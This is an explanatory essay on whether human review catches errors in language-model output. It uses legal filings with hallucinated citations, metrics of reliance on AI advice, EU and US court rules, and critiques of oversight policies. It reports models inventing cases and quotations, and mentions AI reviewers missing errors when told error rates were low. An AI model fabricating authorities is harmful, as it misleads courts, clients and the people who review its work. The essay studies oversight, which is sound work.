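# Human review of language-model work in qualitative research, programming, and financial and legal advice

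## What reviewing a model's work involves and how it is measured

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text in response to instructions. People now use them to draft legal briefs, financial plans, program code and analyses of interviews. The usual safeguard is human review, in which a person checks the output before anyone uses it, then accepts, changes or rejects it. Researchers study whether review works by comparing what the model gets right alone, what the person gets right alone, and what they get right together.

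On 9 April 2026 the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a bankruptcy case. The motion contained several inaccurate citations and misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code, according to The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. Some of the errors were hallucinations, which are plausible material that a model invents. The opposing lawyers raised the problem. Sullivan & Cromwell had policies on the use of AI and a second round of review, but in its letter of apology it told the judge that its lawyers had not followed the policies and that the review "did not identify the inaccurate citations generated by AI" (Carrier Management, 2026). The reviewers also missed other errors, which the firm attributed at least partly to manual work, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated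 material in court filing*.

### Review, steering and audit trails

Somebody had reviewed that motion, so in ordinary speech it had a "human in the loop". *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) defines the phrase as a human decision-maker who keeps the power to override what the model first recommends. The definition doesn't specify what that person checks, which can matter a good deal. In an Illinois case described in Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*, a partner used ChatGPT to write part of a brief, knowing that other partners would review her work. They did, but lead counsel told the court that he did not consider checking the cases to be part of his final review. In December 2025 the court fined the firm $50,000 and the partner $10,000.

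Having a machine check the work again is not human review either. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York lawyer who put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. The court found that 14 of the 60 cases he cited did not exist.

Human review takes place after the model has produced its output, while steering takes place as the model works, as when an analyst defines the topics into which it should sort documents or a programmer tells a coding agent (a model that edits files and runs programs by itself) to try another approach. Steering is easy to mistake for review. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Some described long exchanges in which they kept prompting and approving while paying attention only to whether the end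 result worked.

An audit trail is a record that lets someone trace a result back to its source material and to the steps that produced it. *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, excerpts a case in which a federal court in New York ordered a lawyer to explain in detail how she had drafted two briefs containing fabricated citations. She described her "typical" process but never said where the citations came from. A saved log of her searches, prompts and drafts might have answered the court's question. Keeping a log would not by itself have stopped the briefs from being filed, because someone has to read it to find the errors.

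### What a reviewer can check against

How much a reviewer can achieve depends partly on whether a correct answer exists. The five kinds of work differ widely here.

Thematic analysis is a family of methods for studying interviews and other texts. A researcher attaches short labels (codes) to passages and builds the codes into themes, or patterns of shared meaning. Dissanayake and colleagues analyzed their own interviews in roughly this way. One author coded all the interviews, a second reviewed the coding, and the team grouped related codes into larger patterns. A reviewer can check that a quotation appears in a transcript, but there is no answer key for the themes, and researchers who use some varieties of thematic analysis reject the idea that there could be one.

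A topic model sorts a large collection of documents into topics and describes each one with a list of characteristic words. When a language model does the work, the description is a short name or summary. A reviewer can read some of the documents in a topic to check whether they fit its description. No single set of topics is correct. An analyst might sort complaints to a city council into twelve topics or forty, depending on what they want to know.

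Programming is the easiest of the five to check, since a programmer can run the code and compare the result with what they expected. Dissanayake and colleagues chose it for a controlled experiment partly for this reason. But a test covers only the situations its writer thought of, so code can contain silent defects, which are errors that pass the available tests and produce no visible failure.

Financial advice mixes facts with judgement. A reviewer can look up a fund's fee or a tax threshold and redo a compound-interest calculation. Whether a client should hold more shares depends on the client's aims and tolerance for loss. Even the later result is a poor measure of the advice, because a client can lose money on sound advice or make money on reckless advice.

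Legal advice divides in a similar way, and courts have had to decide which errors count as fabrication. The New York court counted a citation as fabricated only if nobody could find the case by name, or if the case was not where the lawyer said it was and had nothing to do with her point. It did not count real cases on the right subject whose holdings she had completely mischaracterised, though it called those citations grossly misleading. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently Containing Many Hallucinations* (2026), the Oregon Court of Appeals found both kinds of error in a single brief, which contained at least 15 invented cases, at least nine invented quotations, and inaccurate descriptions of real cases. A reviewer can catch an invented case with a quick database search, but has to read a real one to tell whether it has been misdescribed.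 Whether the argument built on it is any good remains a matter of opinion, at least until a court rules.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence, or in spite of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two errors it can cause. In a commission error, a person accepts something wrong that the system suggested, as when a lawyer approves a draft that cites an invented case. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a lawyer does not notice that a draft leaves out the leading case against the client.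 The second error is probably harder to catch, since nothing on the page looks wrong.

Anchoring is the pull that a first suggestion exerts on a later judgement, even when the person is free to depart from it. For numerical estimates, researchers often measure it with the "weight of advice":

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, a model then predicts 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%. The weight given to the model's advice is 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely.

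Rosbach and colleagues ran an experiment of this sort with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 image patches and repeated the task at least two weeks later with predictions from an image model (not a language model) in view. The advice improved performance overall, but it also produced automation bias at a rate of about 7%, which the researchers measured by counting the times an expert dropped a correct first estimate for wrong advice. In their statistical analysis, the model's prediction carried nearly as much weight as the expert's own first estimate, which they interpreted as moderate anchoring. However, by a benchmark they cite, moving about halfway towards independent, well-intentioned advice is generally rational. Judging whether the experts should have moved as far as they did therefore also requires the correct answers.

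### Augmentation, synergy and appropriate reliance

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes augmentation, in which a person with a model does better than the person alone, from synergy, in which the pair does better than both the person alone and the model alone. On average, the experiments it pooled showed augmentation but not synergy. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the same pattern for generative AI.

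Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong, which is the behaviour that would produce synergy. It differs from trust, which is an attitude. A client who distrusts a bank adviser may still take the advice because it seems the best option.

Many common measurements don't capture appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experimental studies. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, eight reported how often people agreed with the model, and eight reported how often people changed their answer after seeing its advice. Agreement rates mean little without the correct answers, because agreeing with the model is good only when the model is right. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, so they provide little evidence about professionals reviewing work in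 their own field.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that get closer. The person answers first, then sees the model's advice, then gives a final answer. The researchers look only at cases in which exactly one of the two was right at the start:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong switches to a correct model.
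- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which a person who was right resists a wrong model.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a person and a model separately answer 100 yes-or-no questions. The person gets 60 right and the model gets 80 right, with the overlap shown below. When their initial answers match, the person keeps that answer.

| Who is right at first | Cases | What the person does after seeing the advice | Right in the end |
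| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 50 | Keeps the answer | 50 |
| Only the model | 30 | Switches in 24 | 24 |
| Only the person | 10 | Resists in 4 | 4 |
| Neither | 10 | Keeps the answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 78 |

Relative AI reliance is 24/30, or 80%, and relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 40%. The final score of 78 is higher than the person's 60, so there is augmentation, but lower than the model's 80, so there is no synergy. Anyone who cared only about the number of right answers would do better to use the model without the reviewer.

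If the switching stays the same, the reviewer would need to resist in at least 7 of the 10 cases, instead of the current 4, for the final score to exceed 80. That score is 50 + 24 + *r*, where *r* is the number of those cases in which the reviewer resists, so it exceeds 80 only if *r* is greater than 6.

The threshold exists because the person refused correct advice in 6 cases, and each refusal lost a point that the model alone would have earned. Each wrong answer the person resists earns one point back. The accounting in Schoeffer and colleagues implies that, in two-way decisions, the pair beats the model exactly when the person overrides more wrong recommendations than correct ones. Here the person overrode 4 wrong recommendations and 6 correct ones, so the pair scored below the model. Being good at spotting errors may not be enough to beat the model. If the person had switched in only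 20 of the 30 cases, resisting all 10 wrong answers would only have tied the model at 80.

The final score doesn't show most of this. A second reviewer who caught no errors, switching in 28 of the 30 cases and resisting in none of the 10, would also score 78.

### What the two measures leave out

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants who saw only the model's verdict switched to correct advice in 29.59% of the relevant cases and resisted wrong advice in 71.87%. A second group, who also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the verdict, switched in 38.87% of cases and resisted about as often. Trust scores barely differed, at 4.45 and 4.4 on a seven-point scale, so a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed the change. The model's overall accuracy was 86%, but the researchers chose hotel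 reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. The percentages may therefore not apply to people reviewing the work of a model that is usually right.

Both measures need a first answer from the person, and Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions don't include one. A lawyer who opens a drafted brief has usually not written their own version, and nobody can say afterwards what it would have contained. The measures also leave out every case in which the person and the model initially agree. In the example, that is 60 of the 100 cases, including the 10 where both are wrong and nothing prompts a second look. They cannot score a set of themes or topics that has no correct version. Neither measure counts time, so a reviewer who takes longer to check a document than it would take to write it could still score very well.

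### The positions in dispute

Many judges and policymakers want a person to check the model's output and take responsibility for it, especially where a mistake could harm someone's health, savings or legal case. Critics reply that reviewers often approve whatever looks finished, so requiring review may lead to formal approval with little checking. Some qualitative researchers would keep models out of interpretive work because they believe researchers must do the interpretation themselves, not just approve it. Others argue that where the model performs better than the reviewer, the reviewer's overrides do more harm than good and the model should work alone. Still others would redesign review, for instance by dividing a task between people and models according to what each does better.

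## The case for requiring human review

Supporters of compulsory review argue that a competent person can recognise many of the errors models make, that someone must be accountable for the result, and that professionals owe clients and research participants human judgement. These arguments don't require people to be more accurate than models, and only the first depends on how many errors reviewers catch.

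### Errors, responsibility and judgement

Asking a model to look again may not help, as the New York lawyer who used three rounds of AI review found. Human reviewers don't have to be cleverer than the model to catch its mistakes if they can check its output against another source. A lawyer can search a legal database for a cited case, a researcher can look up a quotation in the transcript, and a financial adviser can phone a client to ask when she plans to retire.

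Software can also run some of these searches. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recommends using automated citation checkers as well as finding and reading the case. The argument from errors is therefore probably stronger for checks that require some understanding, such as deciding whether a real case supports the point a brief cites it for.

Another argument for human review is that it makes a person responsible for the work. A court can fine or suspend a lawyer, and a client can sue one, but neither can do much to a model. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, decided in Delaware in November 2026, a senior partner had signed a brief containing fabricated quotations and blamed an oversight in a paralegal's check of the citations. According to Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026), the court sanctioned the partner personally but not his firm.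 It described a lawyer's signature as "not a procedural formality; it is a certification to the tribunal". Supporters of review expect personal liability to make the signer check more carefully. With a signature, the court and the client also know whom to hold responsible, even when the check fails, as it did here.

The argument from judgement applies mostly to questions that have no agreed correct answer. Even if a model would give equally good advice on whether to hold more shares, an investor may reasonably want a human adviser to have thought about her situation, and experiments on error rates cannot settle whether she is entitled to that.

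### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes a broad duty of human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Most of Article 14 concerns providers, the companies that build the systems. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the Article names.

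According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use the systems (deployers) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither article requires a person to check every output. The closest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing and border control.

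These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. The National Law Review gives AI used in employment, education and credit assessment as examples, and the original date for these was 2 August 2026.
- 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

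Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring system in November 2027, leave its design unchanged, and never have to meet Article 14 or Article 26 for it. Systems for public authorities are not permanently exempt, but their providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

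The amendments also weaken firms' more general duty to ensure that their staff understand AI sufficiently. The recitals to the new law call only for measures to "support the development" of that understanding. Overseers of high-risk systems must still be competent.

For financial firms, the Act relies partly on existing financial regulation. A bank that follows the internal governance rules in EU financial-services law automatically satisfies the Act's duty to monitor a high-risk system. It keeps the system's logs with its existing records under that law, which could provide part of an audit trail. The bank must still assign a competent overseer. The Act's high-risk list does not include investment advice as such, so an adviser who drafts a retirement plan with a chatbot will generally fall under financial-services law rather than Article 14.

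### What American lawyers must verify

In Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, the American Bar Association advised lawyers on how their existing professional duties apply to generative AI. How much lawyers are expected to check depends on the tool and the task. According to a passage quoted in the National Law Review, a tool designed for legal work "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer has good reason from past experience to rely on it.

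The National Law Review article calls that guidance wrong, and some evidence supports this view. The UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that reported hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for legal research systems that retrieve documents before answering. A lawyer could use such a system for weeks, find it right most of the time, and conclude that she needn't check it.

Courts have recently written stricter rules. In *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, the Supreme Court of Florida (2026) changed what people promise when they sign a court filing. Since 15 June 2026, every signer, with or without legal training, has represented that they have read the document and that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Signers promise that the document has good grounds only "to the best of" their knowledge, but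 the promise about authorities has no such qualification. On a literal reading, someone who checked carefully but missed an invented case has broken the rule, though the court can choose whether to sanction them.

New York's Part 161 also requires lawyers and parties who plan to use AI to understand its capabilities and limitations and to ensure that their submissions are accurate (Black, 2026, *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*).

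The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit has gone furthest. Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026) describes its new Rule 46.5, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. By signing, a person will certify that a human independently verified that:

- the cited authorities exist;
- the quotations and citations are accurate;
- each authority supports the proposition for which the filing cites it;
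- the filing complies with the relevant rules and ethical obligations.

Checking whether each authority supports the proposition it is cited for takes the most work. An amendment that the Supreme Court of Texas has preliminarily approved would not require this check. The final version of the Tenth Circuit's rule covers every filing, whether or not the lawyer used generative AI. The court's September 2026 proposal covered only documents prepared with generative AI, and Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, still describes the rule as limited to those documents.

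Other states have adopted or proposed similar measures. Connecticut's judges now require filers to verify AI-generated citations and evidence independently, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. A committee in Pennsylvania has proposed that filers certify a thorough review, according to the Times Leader's *Pennsylvania may require lawyers, other court filers to verify AI-generated citations*. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) include a guideline on verification.

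Some lawyers think these rules repeat an old duty. Black calls them unnecessary because competent lawyers have always had to read what they cite. According to Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026), a federal judge in Brooklyn held in *Mercante v. Tarzia* in October 2026 that Rule 11 of the federal rules already requires lawyers to read their authorities and so confirm that they exist. Lawyers who object to new rules on this ground still accept that a person must check.

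The rules differ in what they demand of that person:

| Rule | Must a person be involved? | Must the person be competent? | Must anyone show that the check works? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, for high-risk systems, but not for each output | Yes | Not expressly |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Yes, with less checking for some tools | Yes, under the general duty of competence | No |
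| New York Part 161 | Yes, the filer must ensure accuracy | Partly, the filer must understand the tool | No |
| Florida Rule 2.515 | Yes, the signer must read the document | No | No, but a false citation breaches the rule |
| Tenth Circuit Rule 46.5 | Yes, a human must verify four things | No separate requirement | No, a signature is enough |

None of them requires evidence of how many errors the reviewers catch. The AI Act comes closest, because it requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", but regulators still have to decide how to test that. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. Firms may try to rely on even less than a checklist. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from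 IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, teams asked to document their human oversight in practice point to an organisational chart, which shows who is supposed to review the output but not whether they do.

### Why qualitative researchers want an analyst involved

Qualitative researchers have no equivalent of a court rule, but many also call for human review. For *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis*, Ornelas, Araújo and colleagues (2025) held a one-hour workshop with 25 experienced software engineering researchers. They first presented a procedure in which a model proposes codes, groups them into themes and merges overlapping codes, and people validate each result. The procedure leaves the initial reading of the data and the writing of the report to people. Five groups then spent 30 minutes writing opportunities, limitations and recommendations on sticky notes.

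The groups were most protective of open coding, the first pass through the data, in which a researcher labels passages without a fixed list of codes. Two of the five argued that researchers who skip manual coding lose the chance to get to know their material. A lawyer checking a brief usually reads a case to find out whether the draft describes it correctly, but a researcher codes interviews partly to be able to judge the later analysis. Someone who has read only the model's codes may not notice that a neat theme misrepresents what the participants meant.

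Participants also worried that a model reading short quotations would miss their context, and that researchers would "agree with the code without being analytical". One group pointed out that models often produce a very large number of codes, which take more work to review.

The groups were more relaxed about themes. One group recommended that researchers code by hand, let the model suggest themes, refine those themes themselves, and then use the model again to help review them. Another group asked researchers to document their revisions and decisions openly during the reviewing phase. Open coding was the only phase that any group explicitly wanted to keep manual, and three of the five groups did not argue for this.

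This is evidence of what some experienced researchers value, but the workshop did not test whether manual coding makes people better reviewers. The participants had also just seen a procedure with human validation at every stage, which may have influenced their answers. It is plausible that familiarity improves review, but an experiment would have to test this.

### From "can" to "will"

The argument from errors has a weak step. It begins with the claim that a person can catch an error and concludes that requiring review will lead to the error being caught. For that to happen, the reviewer has to look at the right passage, recognise the problem and do something about it:

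chance of correction = chance of looking × chance of recognising the error after looking × chance of acting on it

Requiring reviewers to be competent achieves little if they don't check the work. Suppose a lawyer looks up half of her citations, recognises 95% of the invented cases among them, and removes every one she recognises. She will remove 47.5% of all the invented cases. Training her to recognise every invented case she looks up would raise that figure only to 50%, whereas looking up 90% of her citations with her present skill would raise it to 85.5%.

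Many lawyers evidently don't check AI output properly before filing it in court. The UNC Law Library reports that by early June 2026 a database maintained by the scholar Damien Charlotin contained 1,058 US cases about improper use of generative AI in court filings. Lawyers were responsible in about 420 of them (40%). Nearly all of those lawyers must have known how to look up a case, and they already had a duty to do so, which shows that ability and a legal duty don't guarantee a check. The figures don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings lawyers checked properly, and the database includes only errors that somebody caught and a court reported.

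Errors can remain even after a person checks the work. In *Leiske*, the opposing side told the partner that his brief contained fabricated quotations and inaccurate citations. He filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

In 2024 the Fifth Circuit made a mistake of this sort while warning lawyers about accuracy. Its notice rejected a special certification for AI-assisted filings and reminded lawyers of their existing duties. According to the National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations*, the notice cited a rule about bankruptcy appeals where the court evidently meant one about attorney discipline. A law firm repeated the wrong citation in its analysis, as did another judge, and the error was still on the court's website more than two years later. There is no evidence that AI caused it. The firm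 or the judge could have found it by looking up the rule.

Supporters can reply that vague duties invite this and that specific ones should work better. The lead counsel in the Illinois case did not think his final review included checking citations, a belief he could hardly have held under a rule like the Tenth Circuit's. This reply is fairly convincing for invented cases, which are quick to look up, but less so for misdescribed ones, because reading every authority can take hours and the signature looks the same whether or not anyone has done it. Florida's rule dates only from June 2026 and the Tenth Circuit's from January 2027, so there has been little time to see whether more specific promises lead to more checking.

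## The case that required review often fails

Critics of compulsory review doubt that stricter promises will fix the problem. Some think that supervising an automated system erodes the skills a supervisor needs. Others think the rules require something people can't do, or that proper checking takes up all the time the model saves. Much of this criticism predates language models, and some of it doesn't fully apply to them.

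### Losing the skills a reviewer needs

When a computer takes over the routine work in an industrial plant or aircraft, the human operator still has to watch for faults and take control if something goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation makes both tasks harder.

Operators learn how a plant behaves by running it and seeing the results, and they forget what they don't use. An operator who has spent years watching a computer run the plant may be out of practice when a fault occurs, and handling a fault takes unusual skill. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would never have had that practice.

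Bainbridge also wrote, citing earlier experiments, that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A lawyer can presumably sign a certification in the same way. Even an attentive operator faces what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". A company usually installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly.

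Not all of this applies to people who review documents. Bainbridge's operators had to keep up with a process as it happened, but she thought people working without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which examines lawyers' duties when they use AI, also notes that a lawyer, unlike an airline pilot, can examine the output before relying on it.

The argument about lost practice applies more directly. A junior lawyer who has only ever corrected a model's briefs may not know the law well enough to notice that the leading case is missing. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI. Participants in the programming experiment were often highly confident while missing silent defects. Neither finding shows that lost practice causes missed errors, since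 the first is one person's impression and the experiment did not track skills over time.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or training them on simulators. She added that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to intervene. A law firm that followed this advice would pay associates to draft without the model even as the model improved, which could be hard to justify to clients.

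### Policies that ask for more than people can do

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills and other policy documents. By human oversight he means a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision, as when a judge decides whether to follow a computer's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. He found that the documents take three approaches:

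- Twenty restrict decisions that computers make alone. Green objects that an organisation can escape these restrictions by having someone rubber-stamp each decision.
- Fourteen emphasise an official's freedom to override the algorithm. Green replies that people tend to override the wrong recommendations. In several parts of the US, for example, judges often detained defendants whom the algorithm had recommended for release.
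- Seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it. Some suggest that reviewers need to understand the algorithm, yet Green cites studies in which explanations failed to improve people's decisions and sometimes increased their trust in wrong advice. He also cites evidence that automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify.

Green concludes that the vast majority of research shows people cannot reliably do what these policies require. Some of his evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A higher detention rate doesn't by itself show that the judges were wrong, because a judge may have information about the defendant that the algorithm lacks. Green also mentions an exception, a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose users overrode many of its errors.

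Most of the systems he discusses predict things nobody can look up, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. His argument therefore seems stronger for judgements that have no quick external check, such as whether an investment plan suits a client, than for invented citations, which a lawyer can catch by looking up the case.

Green also objects that oversight policies make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they used their own discretion in sentencing. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly on the ground that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the tool. Green considers this circular. If the score is not allowed to change any sentences, judges have no reason to consult it, and if it is, the court's worries about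 its accuracy remain.

He would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and obtain public approval before adopting the system. He does not want governments to let the algorithm decide alone. Better reviewers would not fully answer his objection, because he thinks some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, are unjust even when the software is accurate.

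### Who takes the blame

Green argues that these policies also shift blame from the people who choose and build a system to the staff who operate it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) had already named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

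Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another reading, which was wrong. The plant's managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

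Elish doesn't claim that this happens with every automated system. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Her article is mainly about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

The partner in *Leiske* does not fit her description well, because he could have looked up the quotations himself. However, his firm avoided sanctions because of its AI policy, even though the check had failed. A junior lawyer told at five o'clock to check 200 citations by midnight would be a much better example of a moral crumple zone.

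### When checking uses up the saving

Even if reviewers could catch every error, checking might take so long that nobody would gain from using the model. Yuvaraj (2025) makes this argument about lawyers in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, claiming that any efficiency gain from AI brings a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand, so the net value is often negligible.

He argues that lawyers can't skip the checking because models have no built-in connection to the facts, users can't see how a model reached its answer, and lawyers have strict duties of honesty to the court. LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, a commentary on the paper, quotes his definition of net value as the efficiency gain minus the cost of verification. In its example, a model does ten hours' worth of research and returns 25 citations, and checking that each case exists and supports the point could take eight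 hours. That figure, about 19 minutes per citation, is a guess.

Yuvaraj has not measured the cost of checking either. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), a summary for general readers, he calls the paradox a hypothesis and accepts that AI can be useful in some contexts. If he is right about the cost, a lawyer who checks everything may lose the saving that made the tool attractive, which would help explain why lawyers skip checks they know how to do.

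### A worked calculation

Suppose a document takes 120 minutes to draft by hand. Drafting it with a model takes 20 minutes and checking the draft takes 60, which saves 40 minutes. Suppose also that 2% of the checked documents still contain a serious error, and that each error takes 40 hours (2,400 minutes) to put right. Assume for the moment that documents drafted by hand never contain serious errors.

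net saving = time by hand − time with the model − checking time − (chance of a missed error × cost of the error)

net saving = 120 − 20 − 60 − (0.02 × 2,400) = −8 minutes

The expected cost of errors is 48 minutes per document, so the lawyer loses 8 minutes on average. Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result:

| Checking time | Chance of a missed error | Saving before errors | Expected cost of errors | Net saving |
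| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 min | 2% | 40 min | 48 min | −8 min |
| 45 min | 2% | 55 min | 48 min | +7 min |
| 60 min | 1% | 40 min | 24 min | +16 min |
| 30 min | 4% | 70 min | 96 min | −26 min |
| 90 min | 0.5% | 10 min | 12 min | −2 min |

If the chance of a missed error stays at 2%, the model saves time only when checking takes less than 52 minutes. If checking stays at 60 minutes, the chance has to fall below about 1.7%. In practice, a hurried reviewer tends to miss more errors. Each percentage point of risk adds an average of 24 minutes, so more careful checking is worthwhile only if it takes less than 24 extra minutes for each point it removes.

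The lawyer might not notice that she is losing time. She saves 40 minutes on 98 documents out of 100 and loses 40 hours on each of the other two. She has about a 55% chance of completing 30 documents without missing an error, so her experience may not warn her. Her client may also bear much of the cost of a missed error.

A reviewer's belief about the error rate may also matter. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which AI reviewers checked AI drafts with a true error rate of 30%. Reviewers who had been told the rate was 3% looked up less information and let more errors through. Human reviewers may or may not react the same way.

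*Counting the Bandages* also does a version of this calculation with real data, from an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. Consultants worked on a task that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4, a model released in 2023, was bad at it. Those without the model took 37.7 minutes on average and got the right answer 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes but were right only 70.6% of the time. Using the model saved 6.8 minutes but made a wrong answer 13.9 percentage points more likely, so it saved time overall only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 49 minutes of a consultant's time. The experiment shows that the loss can be real, but not how often it occurs, because the task was chosen for the model's weakness.

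### Replies to the critics

Some outputs take far less time to check than to produce. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which discusses AI in regulated firms, gives the example of copying specified details from documents, where a tool can pay for itself even if someone reviews everything. If checking took 10 minutes in the calculation above and the other figures stayed the same, the model would save 42 minutes per document. But the paper reaches the same conclusion as Yuvaraj about work that depends heavily on judgement, where checking takes nearly as much effort as making the decision.

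Lawyers may not have to check everything, either. According to *From Process to Evidence*, they can limit the model to subtasks they can verify, or they can verify what they can and accept some risk on the rest, though they may be liable if the unchecked work is wrong.

*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply to Yuvaraj on the Canadian legal website Slaw, objects that lawyers already check their junior colleagues' memos and even partners' drafts, so only the extra checking counts against the model. If a partner would have spent 30 minutes checking a draft written without the model, and the hour of checking replaces that, the net loss of 8 minutes becomes a saving of 22. A British lawyer responded in the comments that establishing that an invented case does not exist can take a long time, a problem that textbooks and established case law don't create.

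Slaw also points out that people make mistakes without AI. A critic who counts the errors that reviewers miss therefore has to count these too. In the experiment with consultants, 15.5% of those working unaided got the answer wrong. If 1% of the documents written without the model in the calculation contained an equally serious error, using the model would add only one percentage point of risk and would save a net 16 minutes.

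Finally, bad review can improve. Green himself says that how much it can improve is an open empirical question, and he cites experiments in which people used an algorithm better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion.

### What evidence would settle the dispute

A firm could test Bainbridge's claim about skills by randomly assigning some trainees to draft documents and others only to review a model's drafts, then checking after a year how many planted errors each group catches. If the reviewers caught just as many, her argument would be weak for this kind of work.

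Researchers could also use planted errors to test Green's claim that people can't do what oversight policies require, as long as the reviewers had a normal workload and didn't know which documents contained the errors. His claim about legitimacy needs a different test, such as checking whether agencies adopt less accurate systems when the law lets them rely on human oversight. Court records and news reports can show who gets blamed when a system fails, but whether that person deserved the blame is a moral question, as is how much risk a lawyer may accept on a client's behalf.

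Testing Yuvaraj's hypothesis would require timing the same work with and without a model, including the checking and any later corrections, and counting the errors that remain in both versions. Researchers would need roughly 2,300 documents in each group to distinguish reliably, by the usual statistical standards, between a 1% and a 2% rate of missed errors. In the calculation above, that one percentage point is the difference between a saving of 16 minutes per document and a loss of 8.

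## The case for keeping models out of interpretive research

Some qualitative researchers believe that a researcher has to interpret her interviews herself, so approving a model's themes is no substitute, however good the themes are. They would object even if reviewers caught every error immediately, unlike the critics discussed so far, who think that reviewers miss too many errors or take too long to find them. How far this objection is right depends on which kind of thematic analysis the researcher is doing.

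### Three families of thematic analysis

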